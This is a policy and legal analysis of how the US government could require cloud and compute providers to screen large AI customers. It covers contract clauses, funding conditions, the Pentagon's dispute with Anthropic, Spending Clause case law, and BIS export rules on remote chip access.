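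A screening clause could usefully copy these deadlines and powers, but not the scope of the GSA text. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and narrowed the text. An Nvidia executive had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the duties on subcontractors now follow the data. Customer screening obligations would have to follow the cloud provider instead, because a high-risk customer's computing job usually involves no government data.

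GSA's method is more promising. It issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that contracting officers could use immediately, without waiting for a formal rule. An agency could add screening terms to its own cloud contracts just as quickly, but a later administration could also withdraw them quickly, which would give providers a reason to delay spending on checks.

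### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its purchasing power against an AI supplier that would not accept its terms. Anthropic prohibited customers from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on the second day.

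The Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk on 3 March and ordered staff to remove them within 180 days, according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the department had also wanted every military supplier to stop contracting with the company.

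Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different legal powers. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and then, in August, ruled it unlawful. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

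The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September under a 2018 law on supply chain security. It held by two votes to one that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November). The dispute was still unresolved in late November, and the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude in the meantime.

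The dispute is an imperfect test of a screening condition, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to impose fewer restrictions on the government, while a screening clause would make a provider impose more on other people. Still, Anthropic did not sign even under the threat of losing military contracts, and this is the best recent evidence of how an AI company responds when its largest possible customer makes a demand it dislikes.

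The department also had difficulty leaving Anthropic. By June it had completed only about two-thirds of the move, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. Replacing a compute provider would probably take longer than replacing a model, because an agency would have to move its data and software as well.

The wider threat was probably more frightening than the lost contracts. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and Anthropic might have lost it if the department could have made all its suppliers cut ties. Even the narrower exclusion spread beyond military work. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This matters for neoclouds because a company with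 few federal sales can still be vulnerable through its suppliers and customers.

That power is also easy to abuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A cloud company that agreed to screen customers for one administration might worry about what the next would add to the contract. In November 2026 President Trump issued an order that makes the White House a gatekeeper between contractors and Congress. Agencies may suspend or debar companies that do not comply, which bans them from new federal contracts, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*.

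Screening would at least be easier for the government to inspect than the AI models it distrusted in Anthropic's case, because an auditor can read a customer file. Government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

### Federal land

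President Biden's executive order 14141 of January 2025 came close to using land for this purpose. It told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites for very large AI data centres and lease them to private developers. The developers would have to pay for construction, supply clean power and follow security guidelines that protected the buildings, the equipment and the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies developing models there would have to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, in evaluating national security risks.

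A customer-screening requirement would have fitted easily with these terms, but they covered only activity at the leased sites. A company with one data centre on federal land and twenty elsewhere could have served a high-risk customer from one of the others.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with executive order 14318, which sped up permits for large data centres but did not repeat the security and evaluation terms. The next day the Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases. Because the new order set no common security conditions, each agency had to negotiate its own with the developer it picked.

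A lease gives the government lasting leverage, because the tenant cannot move the building. But ending the lease on a data centre worth billions of dollars would be as drastic as ending a hospital's Medicare agreement, and the tenant's lenders would fight it. If a property developer leases the land and rents the building to a neocloud, both contracts have to include the screening term.

### Loans, permits and tax relief

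Federal loans often reach cloud companies indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Constellation does not know who rents Microsoft's chips, so the department could have used the loan to get those customers screened only by requiring Constellation to sell its power to companies that screen their customers.

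With a direct loan or grant, the government can set broader terms. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave chip makers money to build American factories. In return, a recipient and its affiliates may not substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the government can demand the money back if they do. The terms therefore apply to the whole corporate group, including its foreign business. The right to reclaim the money also solves the problem with Hill-Burton's one-off grants, because the government keeps leverage after it has paid.

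Permits are worse than grants in this respect because a company needs little more from the permitting agency once it has built the data centre. Companies value a faster permit while chips are scarce, but the high-risk customers arrive after construction.

Tax relief might be the strongest benefit. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the first year instead of spreading it over six. At the 21% tax rate, a company that buys $50 billion of chips saves $10.5 billion under either schedule, but it gets the money sooner under the new law. If it discounts future money at 8% a year, the savings under the slower schedule are worth about $9.2 billion today, so the early deduction is worth about $1.3 billion more.

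In the earlier example of a cloud company with $100 billion of revenue, accepting the screening duty cost $584 million a year, and federal work earned the company $1.6 billion. The tax benefit would therefore give it nearly as strong a reason to accept the duty as all its federal contracts. The benefit would also grow as the company bought more chips to serve private customers, even as the federal share of its revenue shrank. It could also reach neoclouds, which buy very large numbers of chips.

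A neocloud with no taxable profit would gain little from an early deduction, though, and many are still borrowing heavily to expand. Congress would have to change the tax code and prevent companies from putting their chips in a separate business that claimed the deduction while another company served the customers.

| Benefit | What a condition would normally cover | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
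| FedRAMP approval | The approved service | Outside assessors |
| Contract with a term like section 889 | All business of the company that signs | The company, through a yearly certificate, and any auditors the contract adds |
| Land | The leased site | The agency that owns the land |
| Loan or grant | The project, or the whole group under terms like the CHIPS Act | The lending agency, while it can reclaim the money |
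| Permit | The project | The permitting agency, mainly before construction ends |
| Early tax deduction | The company that owns the chips | The tax authority, using a certificate from the Commerce Department |

### Conditions on buyers and the case of synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which suppliers would screen sequences and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. The framework was voluntary for suppliers, but from 26 April 2025 scientists with federal research grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed it.

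EMTALA is a condition on sellers, and binds only those that take federal money. A condition on federally funded buyers can also influence suppliers that have never dealt with the government, because they lose sales if they refuse. But a dangerous customer probably has no federal grant and can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A condition on buyers protects the public only if federally funded buyers matter enough to suppliers that most start screening every customer. In DNA synthesis, many large suppliers already did so voluntarily through an industry group that claims about 80% of world capacity. The funding condition on DNA buyers therefore required little change from them and was aimed mainly at the remaining fifth.

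A buyer's condition that rests on executive policy can disappear before suppliers have adjusted to it, and this one hardly had time to work. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and agencies paused the requirement. The deadline passed in August, and there was still no replacement in early 2026. Around that time, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would place the duty on DNA suppliers directly.

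A condition on where federal contractors rent computing could still cover neoclouds, which are the largest gap in the contract route. Neoclouds have almost no federal revenue, but they rent chips to companies that do. Microsoft alone provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If federal contractors could rent computing only from providers that screened all their large customers, CoreWeave would have to screen or risk losing most of its sales. Section 889 already works this way for equipment. It makes contractors avoid Huawei, so the government doesn't need any power over Huawei itself.

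### A sample clause

A clause that reached the whole company might contain the following terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The contractor, its parent company and every affiliate must screen their large compute customers, whether or not the customer's work has anything to do with a federal contract.
2. A large customer is one that, together with its affiliates, can use 1,000 or more advanced AI chips at once, or uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The contractor assumes that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.
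3. Before giving access, the contractor verifies the customer's legal identity and owners, compares them with government lists and records what the customer plans to do. It repeats the check every year and whenever usage clearly conflicts with the stated purpose.
4. The contractor applies the same procedure to every large customer, including companies in which it has invested. It refuses those the government has barred and restricts those it cannot verify.
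5. The contractor requires its resellers to run the same checks, and rents computing only from providers that do.
6. A customer that the contractor refuses or restricts receives the reasons, unless an investigator objects, and can ask for a review within ten days.
7. A senior manager certifies compliance once a year. Auditors chosen by the government inspect a sample of customer files, and the contractor may not punish employees who report a breach.
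8. After a breach, the contractor has 30 days to correct it. The agency can then withhold part of its payments, later bar the company from new contracts, and end existing ones as a last resort.

The FLOP limit in the second term covers customers who rent fewer chips but use them heavily. About 320 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it over the full 90 days. The third term sets the minimum that EMTALA lacks, and the fourth adds a requirement of even treatment, which is how courts have interpreted "appropriate" in EMTALA.

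Some providers should already be doing part of this work to comply with export controls. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data centre developers to check the identity and purposes of tenants and cloud customers. A customer's signature may not be enough when other facts look suspicious, according to a legal analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026). The clause therefore requires providers to verify what customers tell them.

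The Pentagon can already withhold 5% of payments under some defence contracts when a contractor's accounting or purchasing system has serious faults. It can reduce this to 2% once the contractor is carrying out an acceptable plan to correct them. For the example company, with $4 billion of federal revenue, 5% would be $200 million a year, as much as its compliance budget. The company would get the money back after fixing the problem, so the penalty would be the delay in payment.

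Federal contracts come up for renewal at different times, so adding the clause at each renewal would put the first provider to sign at a disadvantage. EMTALA took effect for every participating hospital on the same day. Part B of section 889 also had a single starting date, and contracting officers had to add its terms to existing open-ended contracts before placing new orders. A screening clause could work the same way, so that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all have to start questioning their customers at about the same time.

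## Legal limits on attaching the duty to federal money

A cloud company that disliked the sample clause might go to court instead of signing it or giving up federal work. Doctors and hospitals have already challenged EMTALA in court. They relied on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment, because EMTALA makes hospitals treat some people who will never pay.

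### The takings argument against EMTALA

In December 1986 a woman named Rivera came to DeTar Hospital in Texas in labour and with high blood pressure. The obstetrician on call, Michael Burditt, sent her to another hospital in an ambulance with no doctor or fetal heart monitor. The health department fined him $20,000, and he argued that EMTALA had taken his services without payment. In *Burditt v HHS* (1991), the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because the hospital had freely chosen to take part in Medicare and Burditt had freely chosen to work with the hospital. He had agreed to its bylaws in 1974, twelve years before EMTALA took effect, but the court considered him free to renegotiate or go elsewhere.

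A cloud reseller that has never dealt with the government would take on the screening duty by choosing to contract with a provider, much as Burditt took on EMTALA's duties through his arrangement with DeTar. The reseller would probably have no better claim than he did.

Ed Fraser Memorial, a 25-bed hospital with the only emergency room in Baker County, Florida, had a more sympathetic case. EMTALA required it to treat federal detainees, and a separate statute capped payment for them at Medicare's rate, which the hospital said was below its costs. In *Baker County Medical Services, Inc. v. U.S. Attorney General*, Judge Jordan (2014) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that the hospital had accepted the obligation by joining Medicare. The hospital argued that Florida law would require it to treat the detainees even if it left Medicare. But it had not sued Florida, and the court would not hold the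 federal government responsible for a state requirement.

The payment cap was in the part of federal law that deals with crime, and neither Medicare's statute nor EMTALA refers to it. A different law may therefore determine how much a company must spend to meet a condition it has accepted. A cloud provider in that position could leave when its contract allowed, but it would have little chance of recovering the extra cost through a takings claim.

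### When leaving would be ruinous

The hospital in Baker County also argued that leaving Medicare would be a grave financial setback. Jordan answered by quoting an earlier case: "economic hardship is not equivalent to legal compulsion". Drug companies have since tested this principle in cases where the economic pressure was much greater.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 requires CMS to negotiate prices for some of the drugs on which Medicare spends the most. A manufacturer that does not reach an agreement owes a tax on every sale of the drug, including sales outside Medicare. The tax starts at about 186% of the price and rises to 1,900% after 270 days, so on a month's supply sold for $521 it would rise from about $968 to about $9,900. The company can avoid the tax by withdrawing all its drugs from two Medicare and Medicaid programmes. Bristol Myers Squibb (2025) told the Supreme Court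 that withdrawal would destroy its domestic business. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which supports the companies, says in *Supreme Court Should Review & Invalidate "Drug Price Negotiation Program"* that Medicare and Medicaid account for half of US prescription drug sales.

In September 2025, the Third Circuit ruled against Bristol Myers Squibb and Janssen, holding that a company acts voluntarily even if only one choice makes economic sense. The judges pointed out that the government is the only lawful buyer of some military hardware, and nobody thinks its suppliers have a constitutional right to better terms. The Supreme Court declined to hear the drug companies' appeals in May 2026 (The Daily Record, *Supreme Court rebuffs pharma challenge to Biden-era drug price*, 2026), which left the rulings in place without endorsing them. Courts in Maryland and Washington, D.C., rejected further suits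 that summer (Dunleavy, *Merck, AZ lawsuits against Medicare price negotiations swatted down*, 2026).

If losing half a market does not count as compulsion, a cloud company that stands to lose 2% to 6% of its revenue could not show that it was compelled. Because federal money is such a small share of revenue, a screening condition is legally safer but also weaker in practice.

The drug companies' best precedent was *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop for nothing. The growers could avoid this only by leaving the raisin business, whereas the drug companies could still sell to private buyers. A cloud provider that gave up federal contracts could likewise keep its private customers. The provider would have a stronger case if the government made screening a condition of something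 the provider needed to rent out computing at all, such as an operating licence.

Judge Thomas Hardiman dissented in the drug case because he thought the companies could not have left in time. The statute required companies to give 11 to 23 months' notice before leaving, and the tax would have started sooner. The majority relied on CMS guidance that allowed an exit in 30 days. A screening clause would therefore be easier to defend if a provider could end its federal work before any penalty began. A quick exit would be a problem for agencies, which need much longer than 30 days to move their systems, but they could keep the service running and release the provider from the new duty during the move.

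Morreim makes the most thorough scholarly case against EMTALA, arguing that it takes property each time a hospital treats someone without adequate payment, even though the hospital chose to participate in Medicare. Morreim accepts that the government may set conditions to make sure public money is spent as Congress intended, but argues that EMTALA covers many more people than Medicare's elderly and disabled beneficiaries. Courts have not accepted this argument. If they did, it would threaten a clause that covered a cloud company's private customers, because that clause would also reach beyond what the government is buying.

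But a provider would still have to show that screening takes its property, which is harder than in the hospital case. A hospital gives away a doctor's time, drugs and a bed, while a provider would pay for checks and lose some sales but give away no computing. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), the government's brief in the drug case, cites a 1979 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers and considered lost profits a weak basis for a takings claim. Screening would probably survive a takings challenge even if the government ordered it directly.

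### Which limits protect companies

Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money comes from the Spending Clause, which lets it tax and spend for the general welfare. The Supreme Court has limited this power, mostly in cases about grants to states, but some of the limits also protect companies.

Congress must give clear notice of the conditions it attaches to federal money. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the statute behind a federal grant programme included a "bill of rights" for people with developmental disabilities. The Supreme Court held that states did not have to fund those rights, because Congress had not clearly made them a condition of the money. The Court applied similar reasoning to a private business in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), in which a deaf and legally blind woman sued a physiotherapy company that refused to provide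 a sign language interpreter. It held that she could not recover damages for emotional distress, because a company taking federal money would not have known that it was accepting that kind of liability.

A clause that only required providers to screen "high-risk customers" would be open to the same objection. The sample clause has a better chance of withstanding it because it specifies a number of chips and an amount of computing. If the Commerce Department is to update those numbers, the clause should provide for that and specify how much warning companies will get.

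The Court added a requirement of relevance in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Court accepted that the drinking age was related to safe roads. *Dole* concerned a state, and it is less clear how close the connection must be for a company. Section 889's ban on Chinese equipment already covers parts of a business that have nothing to do with a federal contract. To justify screening, the government could argue that a supplier that rents machines to hostile hackers is a risk to every agency that uses it. The argument is plausible for customers on shared machines but weaker for a separate data centre that holds no federal data.

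Under current law, the limit on coercion protects only states. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, more than 10% of a typical state's budget, if they refused to expand the programme. The drug companies claimed the same protection. The Third Circuit rejected the claim, saying that the ruling rests on the position of states as separate governments. It added that if companies could make the argument, the government might never be able to renegotiate or end a contract. A state university that rents out computing power might be able to make the argument, but it would have to show that it stood to lose a very large sum.

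The fourth limit is that the government cannot require recipients to give up constitutional rights in exchange for federal money. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Court struck the requirement down because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme as well as within it.

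Cloud companies would probably quote *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Court said that a proper condition leaves the recipient "unfettered in its other activities". The sample clause deliberately governs those other activities. But the rule protects constitutional rights, and no court has recognised a constitutional right to rent out chips without asking who the customer is. EMTALA likewise governs how a hospital treats patients who are not covered by Medicare.

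Some details of the duty could still raise legal problems. The government may ask a provider for a customer's name and total chip-hours, because such factual reporting is incidental to regulating what the provider does. A clause requiring providers to declare publicly that Chinese AI development is a threat would look much like the pledge against prostitution. Requiring providers to rate how dangerous each customer is would fall between the two, since a rating is partly an opinion.

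| Limit | Protects states | Protects companies | What it means for a screening clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear notice (*Pennhurst*) | Yes | Yes | The clause must define the customers and the checks |
| Relation to the programme (*Dole*) | Yes | Partly, mainly where a constitutional right is involved | Stronger for customers near federal data |
| No coercion (*NFIB*) | Yes | No, according to the appeals courts so far | A company cannot escape because leaving would be expensive |
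| No control of rights outside the programme (*Alliance for Open Society*) | Not its purpose | Yes | The clause may require checks but not political statements |

### Conditions that conflict with state law

A contract between a hospital and the federal government can put the hospital in conflict with its state, which never agreed to the contract. This problem arose in *Moyle v. United States* (2024), an Idaho abortion case that the Supreme Court dismissed without deciding. Idaho argued that accepting Medicare money could not entitle a private hospital to break state criminal law. The Prolife Center at the University of St. Thomas (2024) extended this argument in a brief, reasoning that if one state cannot accept federal conditions on behalf of another, a private hospital cannot accept them on behalf of a state either.

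Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, called the argument "difficult and consequential" but thought lower courts should consider it first. Justice Samuel Alito accepted it in his dissent, as Dorf on Law's *The Idaho Abortion Case That Wasn't* (2024) explains. Alito also wrote, in a passage National Review quotes, that courts should resolve any ambiguity in EMTALA in the state's favour. In *Spending Clause Powers at Risk*, Michael and Sakimoto warned fellow health lawyers that most news reports had missed the conservative majority's interest in this question.

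Justice Elena Kagan took the more traditional view that EMTALA overrides state law that stops a hospital from complying. An appeals court ruled similarly in the 1990s in the case of Baby K, which Liu cites as an example of EMTALA displacing state law. Baby K was an infant born with most of the brain missing. Virginia law let doctors refuse treatment they considered inappropriate, but the court held that EMTALA required the hospital to help the child breathe. In *Coventry Health Care of Missouri v. Nevils* (2017), the Supreme Court also held that terms in federal employees' health insurance contracts could override state law, because Congress had written that effect into the statute.

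Suppose a state barred cloud companies from disclosing customers' usage records without a court order. A provider that had accepted a federal screening clause might have to break either the clause or state law. If courts accepted the Idaho argument, state law could take precedence. Congress could reduce the risk by stating that the duty overrides conflicting state laws and by relying on its power over interstate commerce as well as its power to spend. An agency that wrote the clause into its contracts without Congress could not give the duty that legal authority.

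### What an agency can do alone

Congress created EMTALA, but CMS can add some conditions to Medicare without a new law. In November 2021 the health secretary required hospitals and other facilities in Medicare and Medicaid to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, with medical and religious exemptions. The secretary issued the rule without the usual public comment period, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Biden v. Missouri*. Ten weeks later the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect.

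NAAG's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri* explains that Congress had authorised the secretary to set requirements necessary for "the health and safety" of people receiving services in a hospital. Requiring vaccination for the staff who treat them fits that description. On the same day, the Court blocked a rule that would have required large employers in general to have their workers vaccinated or tested. It held that the workplace safety agency's statute did not extend to a risk that people also face outside work. Although one agency's condition survived and another agency's direct order failed, both results depended on what each statute said.

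Even the Medicare power extends only to protecting people whom a hospital is serving, and someone turned away at the door receives no service. CMS would therefore have had difficulty creating EMTALA on its own. A screening duty on cloud companies would fall even further outside such a power, because it would protect people who have no dealings with those companies.

Lee Fleisher of the University of Pennsylvania and Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos of Duke have proposed a use of Medicare's conditions that fits the statute better. They argue that the conditions already require hospitals to have policies on who may use AI in patient care and who monitors its safety. CMS could investigate a death or serious injury involving an AI tool and demand a correction plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, HHS can use existing federal authority to regulate AI safety*. This would also cover software that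 hospitals build themselves, which often falls outside Food and Drug Administration review. The proposal stays within CMS's power because the people at risk are the hospital's own patients.

Federal contracts rest on a different statute, a 1949 law that lets the president set policies for an economical and efficient system of government purchasing. President Biden relied on it in September 2021 to require vaccination for employees of federal contractors. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld orders blocking the mandate, at least for the states and groups that had sued. They read the law as giving the president power over how the government buys, but not over the general health of contractors' staff. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023. Biden dropped the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

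Courts have also divided over Biden's use of the same law to set a $15 minimum wage for work on federal contracts. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2024, but the Tenth Circuit accepted it that year and the Fifth Circuit accepted it in 2025. The Fifth Circuit had ruled against the vaccine mandate, so its judges evidently saw a difference between what a contractor pays employees for government work and those employees' medical decisions.

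An older precedent is more encouraging. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, and the order covered their workforce generally, including people who never worked on a federal contract. It lasted almost sixty years, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An agency acting alone could probably require a provider to screen customers who share machines or a network with federal systems. Those customers might attack the agency's data, so screening them is part of buying a secure service. Requiring the provider to screen all its large customers would look more like the vaccine mandate. The government could reply that a company with hostile customers is a less reliable supplier, but since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A clause broad enough to find most of the dangerous customers would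 be much safer in court if Congress required it by law, as it did with the section 889 clause.

### Why not order providers to screen?

The most serious objection to copying EMTALA is that if Congress has to pass a law anyway, it could simply order every compute provider to screen its customers. *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) strengthens this objection. Some law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded by cutting off federal funds to universities that did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that Congress could have ordered the schools to give recruiters access, so it could also make that access a condition of funding.

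The same reasoning would also support a screening condition, since renting computing power across state lines is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. But if the best defence of the condition is that Congress could have ordered the screening directly, companies and voters may reasonably ask why it did not.

A direct order might resemble the rules for banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report certain transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld its record-keeping rules in 1974. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress told the Treasury to set minimum standards for checking customers' identities. A bank must now obtain a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It cannot avoid this duty by turning down government business. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion for failing to guard against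 money laundering, far more than any EMTALA fine.

The order is much stronger on coverage. It would bind every provider, including neoclouds with no federal customers, and none could opt out as Nutex did. Even a condition that extended to contractors' own suppliers would miss providers outside that supply chain.

The usual argument for a funding condition is speed, which is a good argument if an agency already has the authority to impose one. CMS's vaccine rule took ten weeks to get through the Supreme Court, while Commerce's 2024 identity checks never came into force. But agencies can also issue direct orders quickly when a statute allows it, as BIS did with its interim rule on remote access in November 2026. For a duty covering whole companies, a condition and a direct order would probably both need new legislation, so the condition would lose most of its speed advantage.

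A condition on federal money might still pass more easily than a direct order because it can be added to the defence authorisation act, which becomes law nearly every year. Section 889 was enacted that way. But direct orders can be added to the same bill. The act for 2021 included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, so a statute did not protect that duty from a change of administration either.

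The condition has a clearer advantage in inspection. FedRAMP assessors and defence auditors already visit many large providers, whereas a new law would need an agency to find and train inspectors for the rest. A contract can also include consent to audits. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that police could not demand to see a hotel's guest register on the spot without giving the owner a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let officials read a provider's customer files at will might be unconstitutional for the same reason. Congress could fix this by providing for a quick review, so the condition's advantage is convenience.

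Hospitals' takings claims failed because hospitals join Medicare voluntarily. Voluntary participation matters less for cloud providers, because an order to screen customers would probably not be a taking even if it were mandatory. A company that has agreed to a duty may still resent it less and cooperate more. The main benefit may be political, since legislators who dislike regulating an industry can say that they are only choosing the government's suppliers.

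For these reasons, a direct order from Congress is the better way to require screening of large customers, and a contract condition is mostly useful until Congress passes one. An agency could use contracts to start with customers who share machines with federal systems, learn which checks work and give Congress evidence about their cost. Congress could also combine the two approaches by ordering every provider to screen and making the loss of federal contracts one of the penalties for refusing. Banking law has a similar combination. Banks must check their customers whether or not they want anything from the government, and regulators can end a bank's federal deposit insurance if a court convicts it of money laundering.

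## Chip supply as the condition for screening

Congress has not ordered compute providers to screen their customers, but the Commerce Department already decides who may receive advanced AI chips abroad, and Nvidia decides which of its buyers get them first. In 2026 both began asking who would rent the chips. A neocloud loses little by refusing a clause in a federal contract, but a condition on chips is much harder to refuse because without chips it has nothing to rent out.

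### Why renting out a chip was not an export

BIS can require a licence when a company ships a controlled item out of the United States (an export), sends it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or changes its user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The agency's authority therefore continues after the first sale and extends to foreign companies that have no other dealings with the US government.

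For years BIS applied that authority to chips but not to the computing done on them. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip from a data centre in Malaysia, which needed no licence to provide it.

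In November 2023 BIS closed a related gap by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. A year later it issued guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). Data centre operators whose conduct was otherwise lawful did not have to stop using chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore still rent advanced chips abroad without a licence, although it needed one to own them.

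### Customer checks as a condition of selling to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer screening an explicit condition of receiving chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covered Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. BIS had previously presumed it would deny licenses to export these chips to China, but it would now consider applications case by case if the exporter certified that the sale met a list of conditions.

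Several of these concern the people who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must keep out anyone working for a foreign military or its intelligence services, or on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The recipient may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

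This is close to the EMTALA arrangement, since a cloud company in Shanghai would have to screen its customers to get H200s. It also has EMTALA's weakness. BIS wants "rigorous" procedures but sets no minimum, so the exporter could submit a description of a poor check. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee must test the chips' performance, but nobody independent has to test the customer checks. BIS can verify the certifications however it chooses, but it would need some cooperation from Beijing to inspect a data centre in China. The recipient would also have to turn away its own country's armed forces, which it may not be free to do.

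BIS expected the change to add only about 100 licence applications a year. It kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, and did not act on the rental of other companies' chips there until the autumn.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. China is the most commercially important of them. The bureau will review applications case by case.

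A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest.

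How to count customers is less clear. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "companies" and its fuller explanation to "an entity", so ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 chips each might count together or separately. This could decide whether a medium-sized data centre needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

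The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. As in Commerce's 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness that a use is highly probable, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS has increasingly emphasised this part of the definition, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

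The seller therefore has to learn who the data centre's customers are, and the easiest way is to make the data centre find out and report back. BIS has in effect added a screening duty to the chip supply chain, much as section 889 made contractors check their own suppliers for Huawei equipment.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre abroad later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made servers, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content. These provisions help avoid the weakness of Hill-Burton's one-off grants.

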